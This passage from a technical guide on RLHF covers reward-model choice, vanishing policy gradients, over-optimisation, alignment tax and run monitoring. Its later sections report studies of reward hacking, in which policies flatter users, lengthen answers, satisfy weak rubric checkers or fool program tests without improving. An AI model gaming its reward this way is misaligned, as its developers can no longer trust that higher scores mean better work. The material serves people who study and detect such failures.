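| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both teams found that SFT made the network better at judging answers. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results, most of the improvement came from safety, where the score rose from 64.7 to 84.9, and from difficult chat questions, where it rose from 53.7 to 70.8. The base model already scored 93.9 on easy chat questions. A base model can apparently tell a good answer from an obviously bad one, but it has more trouble when a bad answer looks good.

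The teams disagree about the stages after SFT. Ahrabian and colleagues measured a relative drop of 3 to 5%, mostly in reasoning, and suggest that alignment training slightly damages other abilities. Malik and colleagues found no such drop when they trained on both sets of comparisons. When they used only one set, their SFT checkpoint scored 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than the later ones, but they had also tried more training settings on it, which gave it more chances to score well.

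The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Malik and colleagues used about 350,000 comparisons, while Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 10,000. With less data, the result depends more on the original network. Each study also relies on a single sequence of checkpoints. An SFT checkpoint is a safe default, but there is little reason to reject a later checkpoint without testing it.

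### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

A benchmark counts all wrong rankings equally, but their effect on training depends on the policy. Suppose two reward models are both 90% accurate. One makes its mistakes on answers the policy never produces, while the other gives an extra point to answers that begin by flattering the user, which the policy produces 5% of the time. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, that extra point would raise the share of flattering answers to 89% at the optimum.

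Accuracy also does not measure how widely the reward model's scores spread over the policy's likely answers, and this spread affects how fast the policy trains. In experiments with 13 reward models and four policies, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that the correlation between accuracy and the policy's real improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Two reward models with similar accuracy can lead to opposite results. *R-Align* (2026) trained a Qwen3 8B policy separately with two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their judgement. Both had similar benchmark scores, and the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy became much worse at general tasks, science, coding and following instructions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training with a leading Skywork reward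 model raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered IFEval scores.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, tried to improve the network before training it on human preferences. They first trained it to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, then fine-tuned it on human rankings. The resulting reward model, POLAR, scores a new answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences about equally well. But when Dou and colleagues used them to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its average on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 52.7 with the smaller version and to 56.3 with the larger. Leaving out the first stage of POLAR's training also hurt the trained policies more than it hurt preference accuracy.

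Accuracy is still useful for rejecting bad reward models. NVIDIA's researchers found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best one. Accuracy also predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same Tülu checkpoint, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

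### Matching the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues also used PPO to train the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with 17 different reward models. The prompts came from the Tülu comparisons, and β was 0.05. Before PPO, the checkpoint averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones built on Tülu | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
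| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tülu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tülu but trained only on Skywork comparisons | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine decent reward models, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made only about one point of difference after PPO. All nine improved the policy by 5.4 to 6.6 points. The Llama reward models had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

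The comparison data cannot explain the Llama result, because one of those reward models was trained only on Tülu data, like most of the successful ones. Pretraining cannot explain it either, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model. The match doesn't have to be exact. Two of the nine decent reward models started from Tülu's final checkpoint instead of the SFT checkpoint, and they worked about as well as the rest.

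The Llama reward models could probably score Tülu's answers well, because in the best-of-16 tests they picked better answers from the same Tülu checkpoint than any of the other reward models did. If poor scoring was the problem, it probably became one only after PPO had changed the policy's answers.

Another possible explanation for the poor PPO results is that a reward model favours answers like those of the model it came from. Malik and colleagues tested this separately by having reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. They found a slight but statistically significant preference for answers from the reward model's own family. A Llama reward model could therefore push a Tülu policy towards answers that sound like Llama's but are no better. The test does not show that this preference caused the poor PPO results.

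The scale of the scores may also matter. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so one β can be right for one reward model and too low for another. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a lower β of 0.0325, and the gap remained. This is only a partial test, because a reward model with widely spread scores would need a higher β.

A fourth possibility involves PPO's value model, a second network trained to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Developers often start this network as a copy of the reward model. If the reward model comes from a different family than the policy, the copy might predict rewards less accurately for the policy's unfinished answers. Malik and colleagues did not test this. A simple test would be to replace PPO with RLOO, which has no value model.

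Malik and colleagues blame unfamiliar prompts for the poor results of the two reward models trained on Skywork data. But the Skywork dataset also has different answers and labels from Tülu's, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* supports their explanation, reporting that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. NVIDIA's researchers therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own data. They also removed mathematics prompts because including them lowered a mathematics score by 2%.

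Results from other policies suggest that mismatched reward models can still help. Besides POLAR, Dou and colleagues tested five existing reward models on four policies. Most of the 20 combinations paired models from different families, yet 18 improved the policy's average score, one left it unchanged and one lowered it slightly. The Llama policy's average rose by 1.9 points with a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the few matched cases, and by 2.1 points with a larger Skywork reward model built on Gemma. *Nemotron-Cascade* also used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model for its 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and their scores on Arena-Hard, a chat test with an AI judge, rose by 18 to 20 points.

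The reward model and the policy don't have to share an origin, but the drop in Malik and colleagues' experiment is large enough that it's worth checking whether they do. Instead of downloading a high-scoring reward model, Malik and colleagues recommend using its data and training settings to train a network from the same family as the policy. They tested only reward models with the same tokenizer as Tülu, so the effect across more distant families is less clear.

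### Values that come with the network

Two equally accurate reward models can also favour different values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* using exhaustive token search. This method gives the reward model a question that has a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scores every token in the vocabulary as a reply. Sorting the scores shows which of all possible one-token answers the model rates highest and lowest, without sampling. Earlier work applied the method to two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

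To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, they scored only words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. One dictionary covers agency (words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

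When the question was about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the reward models were not simply scoring familiar words higher. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma reward models included five communion words and no agency words. Those of the Llama reward models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so the Llama models also favoured communion overall, but less strongly.

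The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words before any fine-tuning. To test how well preference data can remove it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset suggested that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 or more, far more than most developers with a weak model and a small budget will have.

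Even 100,000 comparisons did not always close the gap between reward models built on different starting models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and it still differed from the Llama reward model after 106,000 comparisons. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Their training included a term that preserved the network's ability to generate text, and this may also have preserved its values.

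A plausible reason for this persistence is that few comparisons involve freedom or love. Labels that mostly reflect whether an answer is accurate or ends properly leave the network's other preferences largely unchanged. Comparisons between a weak model's answers probably change those preferences even less, because more of the choices depend on basic faults.

The network chosen for the reward model therefore affects its values as well as its ability, so a higher RewardBench score isn't enough reason to choose one network over another. Using the same model family for the reward model and the policy also has a drawback, because the two may share a bias that neither the reward nor the KL penalty would correct. Christian and colleagues did not train policies with these reward models, so it remains uncertain how much the bias affects longer answers after RLHF.

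### Choosing a reward model

A developer with a few thousand comparisons can compare candidates in five steps.

1. Shortlist three or four networks. One should be the policy's own SFT checkpoint. Another should be a larger model from the same family, ideally after the same SFT, and a third could be a strong instruction-tuned model from another family. An existing open reward model is worth including because it costs nothing to train. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, used one from Skywork.

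2. Train the candidates on the same comparisons, with a few learning rates and one or two passes for each. Then measure accuracy on about 500 held-out comparisons between the policy's own answers, using prompts that none of the candidates has seen. With so few comparisons, a candidate that leads by one point has not clearly won.

3. Have each candidate pick its favourite of 16 answers to each of 100 prompts, and ask a trusted judge to compare the favourite with a randomly chosen answer. This checks the top of the candidate's ranking, where overrated answers tend to appear. If the judge prefers the favourite only slightly more than half the time, the reward model has little to teach this policy.

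4. Look for unwanted preferences. The developer can write 50 or so pairs of equally competent answers that emphasise different values, styles or lengths, and compare the gaps in score. If a candidate consistently favours one side for no good reason, the developer can collect comparisons on that subject or choose another network.

5. Run a short trial of reinforcement learning with the best two candidates. If one of them comes from another family, the other should come from the policy's own. Since their scores may have different scales, each candidate needs its own β, chosen so that both policies move about equally far from the reference model.

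The trial should use prompts like those in the reward model's training data. *Rufus-Air* reports that an unfiltered set of prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding. *Rufus-Air* measured the reward on a separate set of prompts every five steps and tracked answer length. Both checks take little compute, but a rising reward is not enough to show that training is going well, because in *R-Align* the reward rose even as one policy collapsed.

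The clearest sign of a mismatch is a reward that keeps rising while scores from an independent judge do not. Other signs are answers that get longer without becoming more useful, and falling scores on skills the training was not meant to change. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, for example, IFEval scores fell by 12 to 21 points during RLHF while most other results improved. NVIDIA's researchers attributed this partly to a conflict between showing the qualities people prefer and following strict instructions, and later trained on instruction following separately.

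If only the candidate from another family shows these signs, the developer can apply that candidate's training recipe to a network from the policy's own family. If both candidates show them, the developer should first check the prompts and β, then collect comparisons between the trial policies' current answers and retrain the reward model on those comparisons.

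## Optimising the policy from weak and strong starts

Policy training can begin once the developer has a reward model or an automatic check. A weak starting model can fail at this stage by hardly changing, because everything it writes gets about the same score. It can also change a lot and earn much higher scores, but mostly by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### How the policy gradient vanishes

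For one prompt, and leaving out the KL penalty, policy-gradient methods estimate

∇ E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ ( r(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

and move the policy's weights in that direction. Both averages are over answers that the policy writes. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make answer y more likely. The baseline b is usually the policy's average reward on the prompt, so answers that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely.

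If all the likely answers get the same score, whether high or low, r(x, y) − b is zero for each of them and the gradient vanishes. An excellent answer adds little to the gradient if the policy almost never writes it, because the formula weights each answer by its probability.

GRPO estimates this gradient from a group of sampled answers. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a pass/fail reward, if one of eight answers passes, it gets a weight of +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If all the answers fail or all pass, every weight is zero.

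| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 8 with a mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1% | 92% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | 57% |
| 30% | 6% | 94% |
| 99% | 0% | 8% |

With groups of 8 sampled answers, a batch of 1,000 prompts contains about 940 useful groups (those with both correct and incorrect answers) at a 30% success rate. At 1% it contains about 77 but takes just as much compute to generate. Getting one useful group at a 1% success rate takes about 104 sampled answers with groups of 8 and about 135 with groups of 64, so larger groups don't fix the inefficiency. Raising the success rate to 10% reduces the number to about 14 with groups of 8.

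### Why a little supervised fine-tuning restores it

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the size of the gradient on a prompt is limited by the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each iteration. They also trained two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5, on seven text-generation datasets. On three of these, many prompts had a near-zero reward standard deviation and a low average reward, because the pretrained model often continued the prompt instead of doing the task, which made all its answers about equally bad.

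One of the three, NarrativeQA, asks questions about a passage. These are the average rewards on its training prompts:

| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with default settings | 0.10 |
| Learning rate 10 to 1,000 times higher | 0.01–0.05 |
| Sampling temperature of 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01–0.08 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.54 |

A higher learning rate enlarges the update for the whole batch, so prompts with a wide spread of scores still dominate it. Higher temperatures and entropy bonuses make the answers more varied, but most possible answers to a question are bad, so the extra variety seldom includes a good one. SFT doesn't have this problem because its gradient depends on how improbable the demonstrated answer is. After a short SFT phase with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual training steps, reinforcement learning reached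 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

To rule out the possibility that the policy never found the good answers, the team built small classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the gradient exactly, without sampling. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on inputs where the model's likely answers were all equally wrong, while SFT learned them quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time proportional to at least 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, and SFT needs at most about log(1/s). If s is 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 for reinforcement learning and about 5 for SFT, up to constants.

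None of these rewards came from human feedback, and the models were small even for 2023. The result still fits the later finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that a small number of demonstrations solves the cold-start problem.

### Scores that never tie

A learned reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so a weak policy trained with one may appear to be learning when it isn't. Suppose eight answers about the wine-stained jumper all recommend boiling water, and their scores differ by a few hundredths of a point. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the highest-scoring answer gets a weight of about 1.5, the same as if the scores had differed by several points. The update is as large as usual, but it may mostly reflect the reward model's errors. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used the same normalisation for PPO.

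Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a higher score is real. If the score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of score brings on average

variance of true quality / ( variance of true quality + variance of error )

points of true quality. Take the two SFT checkpoints compared earlier, whose answers had standard deviations in quality of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, and a reward model whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. For A, half of any gain in score is real, and for B, 90% is. For the boiling-water answers, if their quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, only 4% is real.

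A developer can estimate this fraction before training the policy. The developer trains two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons, uses both to score the same 16 policy answers to each of 200 prompts, and calculates the correlation between their scores within each prompt. If the two models' errors are unrelated and equally large, the average correlation equals the fraction. Two reward models built on the same network probably share some mistakes, which would make the estimate too high, so a low correlation is more informative than a high one.

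### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the earlier analysis to RLHF. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that the policy writes to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference in score between two sampled answers:

Var[ r(x, y) ] = ½ · E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )² ]

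Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly, while reward variance measures how far apart their scores are. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that clearly separates good answers from bad ones has no variance on a policy that writes only bad ones.

Their first theorem shows that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum training time ten times longer. This bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, with or without a KL penalty. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

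The second theorem separates speed from accuracy. For any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow, because it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. There is also a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but teaches quickly, because it places one good answer far above everything else. With that reward model, the training time is at most proportional to

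1 / π₀(y|x)

where y is the good answer. This is where the quality of the starting model enters directly. If a model writes the good answer 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, the guaranteed time is 100 times longer.

The guarantee also requires a small KL penalty coefficient β, with an upper limit proportional to the same starting probability. A weak start therefore needs a low β to make progress, but a low β also makes the reward model easier to exploit.

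According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the starting policy, even among policies that are equally good on average. For example, suppose cool water and dry cleaning are both good advice for the jumper, but one reward model scores only cool water highly and another scores only dry cleaning highly. A policy that sometimes suggests cool water and almost never suggests dry cleaning will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second.

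All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps. The last two also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each answer, so learning about one answer does not affect similar ones. Real models generalise between answers, and the policy in the experiments that follow learned from sampled answers rather than exact gradients.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

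Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on demonstrations and then trained it with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback. In place of human judgement, they used a strong existing reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models, each on a different mix of on-policy comparisons (between the policy's own answers) and off-policy comparisons (from UltraFeedback). They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. All the reward models gave scores on the same overall scale.

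| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models, even though the compressed model was perfectly accurate. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. That advantage did not last, because the true reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward model and could then fall.

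After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. There were only about half a dozen reward models, and the artificial one lowers the correlation for accuracy, so the ranking of these measures matters more than the exact figures. A developer who chose whichever of the five learned models was most accurate on a public dataset would have picked the one trained entirely on off-policy data, which had the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers.

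High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models and several Pythia and Llama policies, the least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gain in its own scores, but not in the true reward. Which reward model raised the true reward the most depended on the policy.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it wouldn't help. When the expected gradient is small, the estimate from a few samples is mostly noise, and scaling up the scores also scales up the noise. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the pattern. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably has the same weakness. The team suggests encouraging larger margins when training the reward model, but has not tested this. Training the reward model on comparisons between the policy's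 own answers was the change that worked in their table.

### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

If a policy does start to change, its scores can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, and then used PPO to train policies against the smaller models. They treated the large model's score as the true reward.

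The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain closely followed

R(d) = d · ( a − c · log d )

where a and c depend on the reward model. By this formula, the gain peaks at d = exp( a/c − 1 ) and is completely gone at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence. Larger reward models had a smaller c, so their peak came later and was higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

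Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to answers that differ from anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the policy may learn to write answers far longer than any in that data. The reward model's random errors also make its score rise faster than the true reward, but on their own they would not make the true reward fall.

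### How far a weak start has to travel

There is a limit to how much improvement a given divergence can buy. If the true quality of the starting policy's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy at divergence K from it can gain at most

σ · √(2K)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves this limit for any method of choosing answers. Rearranged, this means that a gain of g points requires a divergence of at least g² / (2σ²). The table applies this bound to the earlier checkpoints and two invented weaker models, each of which must reach an average quality of 8.

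| Starting model | Average quality | Standard deviation | Least divergence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint B | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Weak but varied | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Checkpoint A | 6.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Weak and uniform | 3.0 | 0.5 | 50 |

If the true reward peaks at a divergence of 4, only checkpoint B can reach the target before over-optimisation sets in. A weak start is therefore more prone to over-optimisation because it must diverge further to reach the target, even if the reward model is no worse at judging its answers. A narrow spread can be a greater disadvantage than a low average.

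More comparisons move the peak only slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that M comparisons also limit the gain, to

σ · √( 2 log(1 + 2pM) )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Nobody can measure p for a real model. If it were 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the limit by 20%. Tripling the spread of the starting model's answers would triple it.

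They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best true gain closely followed the square root of log M. They used the same starting policy throughout, so the experiments support the part of the formula about comparisons but don't test the part about spread. They also used best-of-N sampling and reweighted samples rather than reinforcement learning. Their divergence figures don't transfer directly to PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO produces far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain.

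### What happens with larger policies

Most of the experimental evidence comes from comparing small policies with large ones. Size is an imperfect proxy for the quality of the starting model, but these comparisons allow some checks.

Small policies gain more from a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both after SFT. The larger one started higher and gained less but was still better overall, so a larger gain doesn't make the weaker model the better start. Hou and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters. The average gain on mathematics, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. A strong policy has fewer mistakes left to correct, and a reward model much smaller than the policy may not detect those that remain.

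Their result on over-optimisation partly contradicts the idea that weak policies are more exposed to it. True quality peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting policy for both sizes, and the gap between score and true quality was almost the same too, so the smaller policy was no more exposed at equal divergence. It would still need to diverge further to match the larger one, but its true quality peaks at about the same point. They tested only two sizes, and say that a more careful study might find trends they missed.

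*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They were trained on medical questions, with a weak language model checking their answers against a list of criteria. All three learned to satisfy the weak checker without satisfying a stronger panel, at comparable rates, but the larger policies still scored higher with the panel.

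Other experiments found that small policies were more vulnerable to reward hacking, which means exploiting a faulty reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained to summarise Reddit posts with a variant of GRPO won only 29% of comparisons, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy won 87%, up from 46% after SFT. A method designed to resist reward hacking raised the small policy to 79% but the large one only to 89%, so hacking probably caused much of the small policy's poor result. The comparison between the two sizes is imperfect because different judges labelled the training data and the larger policy had only one run. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger policies on questions about images, though some remained even at 32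 billion parameters.

Two other papers report the opposite trend. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking was more common at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with a judge that reasons before scoring. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest quality but peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter one peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded run ended.

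These results may differ because some exploits are easier than others. Even a weak policy can learn to write longer answers, but fooling an automatic test of a program takes some programming skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A developer with a weak model should probably watch for length, formatting and flattery first, and one with a strong model should also expect the peak early in the run.

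None of these studies compared a weak and a strong start of the same size with the same learned reward model, so the argument that weak starts are more exposed rests mainly on the distance they have to cover.

### Losses in other abilities

Preference training can also damage skills that it doesn't target. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models of up to 52 billion parameters before and after RLHF. The small models got substantially worse on a wide range of language benchmarks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and did as well as before when it contained some. RLHF probably taught these larger models to recognise what kind of answer a question required, which they would otherwise have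 learned from examples in the prompt.

For several years this was the main evidence that RLHF suits strong models better. It is now a less useful guide to model size, because a current model with a few billion parameters is far more capable than one from 2022. Larger models can also lose skills, as the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in *Nemotron-Cascade* did on IFEval.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the losses grew as the reward rose, so a weak starting model that needs a long run is likely to lose more. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best balance between reward and losses of the remedies it compared. A developer can test several proportions of the two sets of weights without any more training. Ouyang and colleagues had instead mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

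### Signs to watch during a run

When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but results on most benchmarks improved early and then levelled off. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that the checkpoint with the highest training reward was the last one, which the panel rated 0.45 to 1.81% worse than the best checkpoint.

The developer therefore needs a second measure of quality. One option is to have a trusted judge regularly compare the current policy's answers with the starting model's on 200 fixed prompts. The win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small dip may be chance.

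Bai and colleagues used a check that needs fewer resources and can run more often. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one model to train the policy and the other only to monitor it. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This check detects errors specific to one half of the data, but not faults that both halves share, such as annotators' preference for long answers.

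It also helps to record the KL divergence, the spread of scores within each prompt, the answer length, and the entropy or self-BLEU of the answers. The table shows what different combinations suggest.

| What the run shows | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Flat reward, and most groups tie | The policy almost never succeeds | A short round of SFT on such prompts, or easier prompts |
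| Flat reward, and scores are close together | The reward model barely separates the policy's answers | Comparisons between the policy's own answers, then a new reward model |
| KL rises, but the two reward models rank answers differently | Training is following the reward model's errors | More comparisons before any more training |
| Reward and KL rise, but judged quality does not | Over-optimisation | The checkpoint with the best judged quality, then fresh comparisons |
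| Answers to one prompt become nearly identical | The policy has settled on one kind of answer | Stop if the answers are good; otherwise go back and raise β |
| Scores on other skills fall | Alignment tax | Weight averaging or a shorter run |

When reward is flat, it makes more sense to sort the existing prompts by their spread of scores, train on those with a useful spread, and write demonstrations for the rest than to raise the learning rate or add prompts. The NarrativeQA results are evidence against raising the learning rate. As for adding prompts, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) selected prompts for training and found that performance fell when it increased the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50%.

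A rising KL is normal, and no single value shows that it has become harmful. Hou and colleagues found that GRPO moved much further from the SFT model than PPO did, but the two had similar benchmark results. It is more useful to compare judged quality with KL within a single run. If quality levels off while KL keeps growing, more training with the same reward model is unlikely to help.

Raising β is a limited remedy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from the starting model but did not improve the true reward at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds, a developer who has saved checkpoints regularly can get most of the benefit by going back to an earlier checkpoint, without another run.

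Fresh comparisons can raise the peak. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, retraining the reward model between them on the current policy's answers, the formula for over-optimisation predicts an additional true gain of c · d · log k. At the distance where a single run would have peaked, three rounds would give about 2.1 times the gain of that run. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller. The improved policy is also a better source of answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that, with a KL penalty, the guarantee on a policy's coverage of the optimum gets stronger as the policy gets closer to the optimum.

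Each round of labelling needs enough comparisons to be worthwhile. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Those models had no other comparisons to learn from, so a later round that adds to existing comparisons may need fewer.

Collapsing variety is harder to judge, because training is meant to cause some narrowing by making bad answers rare. Narrowing becomes a problem when the answers are still mediocre, because the spread of scores shrinks along with the variety and the gradient vanishes again. The developer should then return to a checkpoint from before the collapse and train with a higher β. If variety collapses again, the starting model probably had too few good answers to build on, and another round of SFT or a different starting model is likely to help more than further changes to the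 reinforcement learning.

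## Skipping supervised fine-tuning by starting from a stronger base model

Some base models already answer well enough for reinforcement learning to start on them directly, without SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made this approach prominent. DeepSeek made it in early 2025 by running GRPO with verifiable rewards on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Many open projects then copied the method, mostly for mathematics. DeepSeek still used a round of SFT before reinforcement learning for R1, the model it released alongside R1-Zero.

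### What base models can do before training

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the base models behind these projects 500 mathematics questions each. They had GPT-4o mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question came inside a template, a fixed text that presents it as part of a conversation. Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in the pretraining data, which would make these base models partly fine-tuned already.

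A capable base model can score poorly because of the prompt template, so a developer who tests only one template may wrongly reject the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own template and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

All the base models produced correct answers within eight attempts at least some of the time, so reinforcement learning had some to reward. DeepSeek-V3-Base also checked its own work in some answers, a behavior that many people had attributed to R1-Zero's training.

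Longer answers are weak evidence of better reasoning in a run that skips supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many took as a sign of improvement, but Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO could also have caused the growth. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one.

### Training base models on preferences

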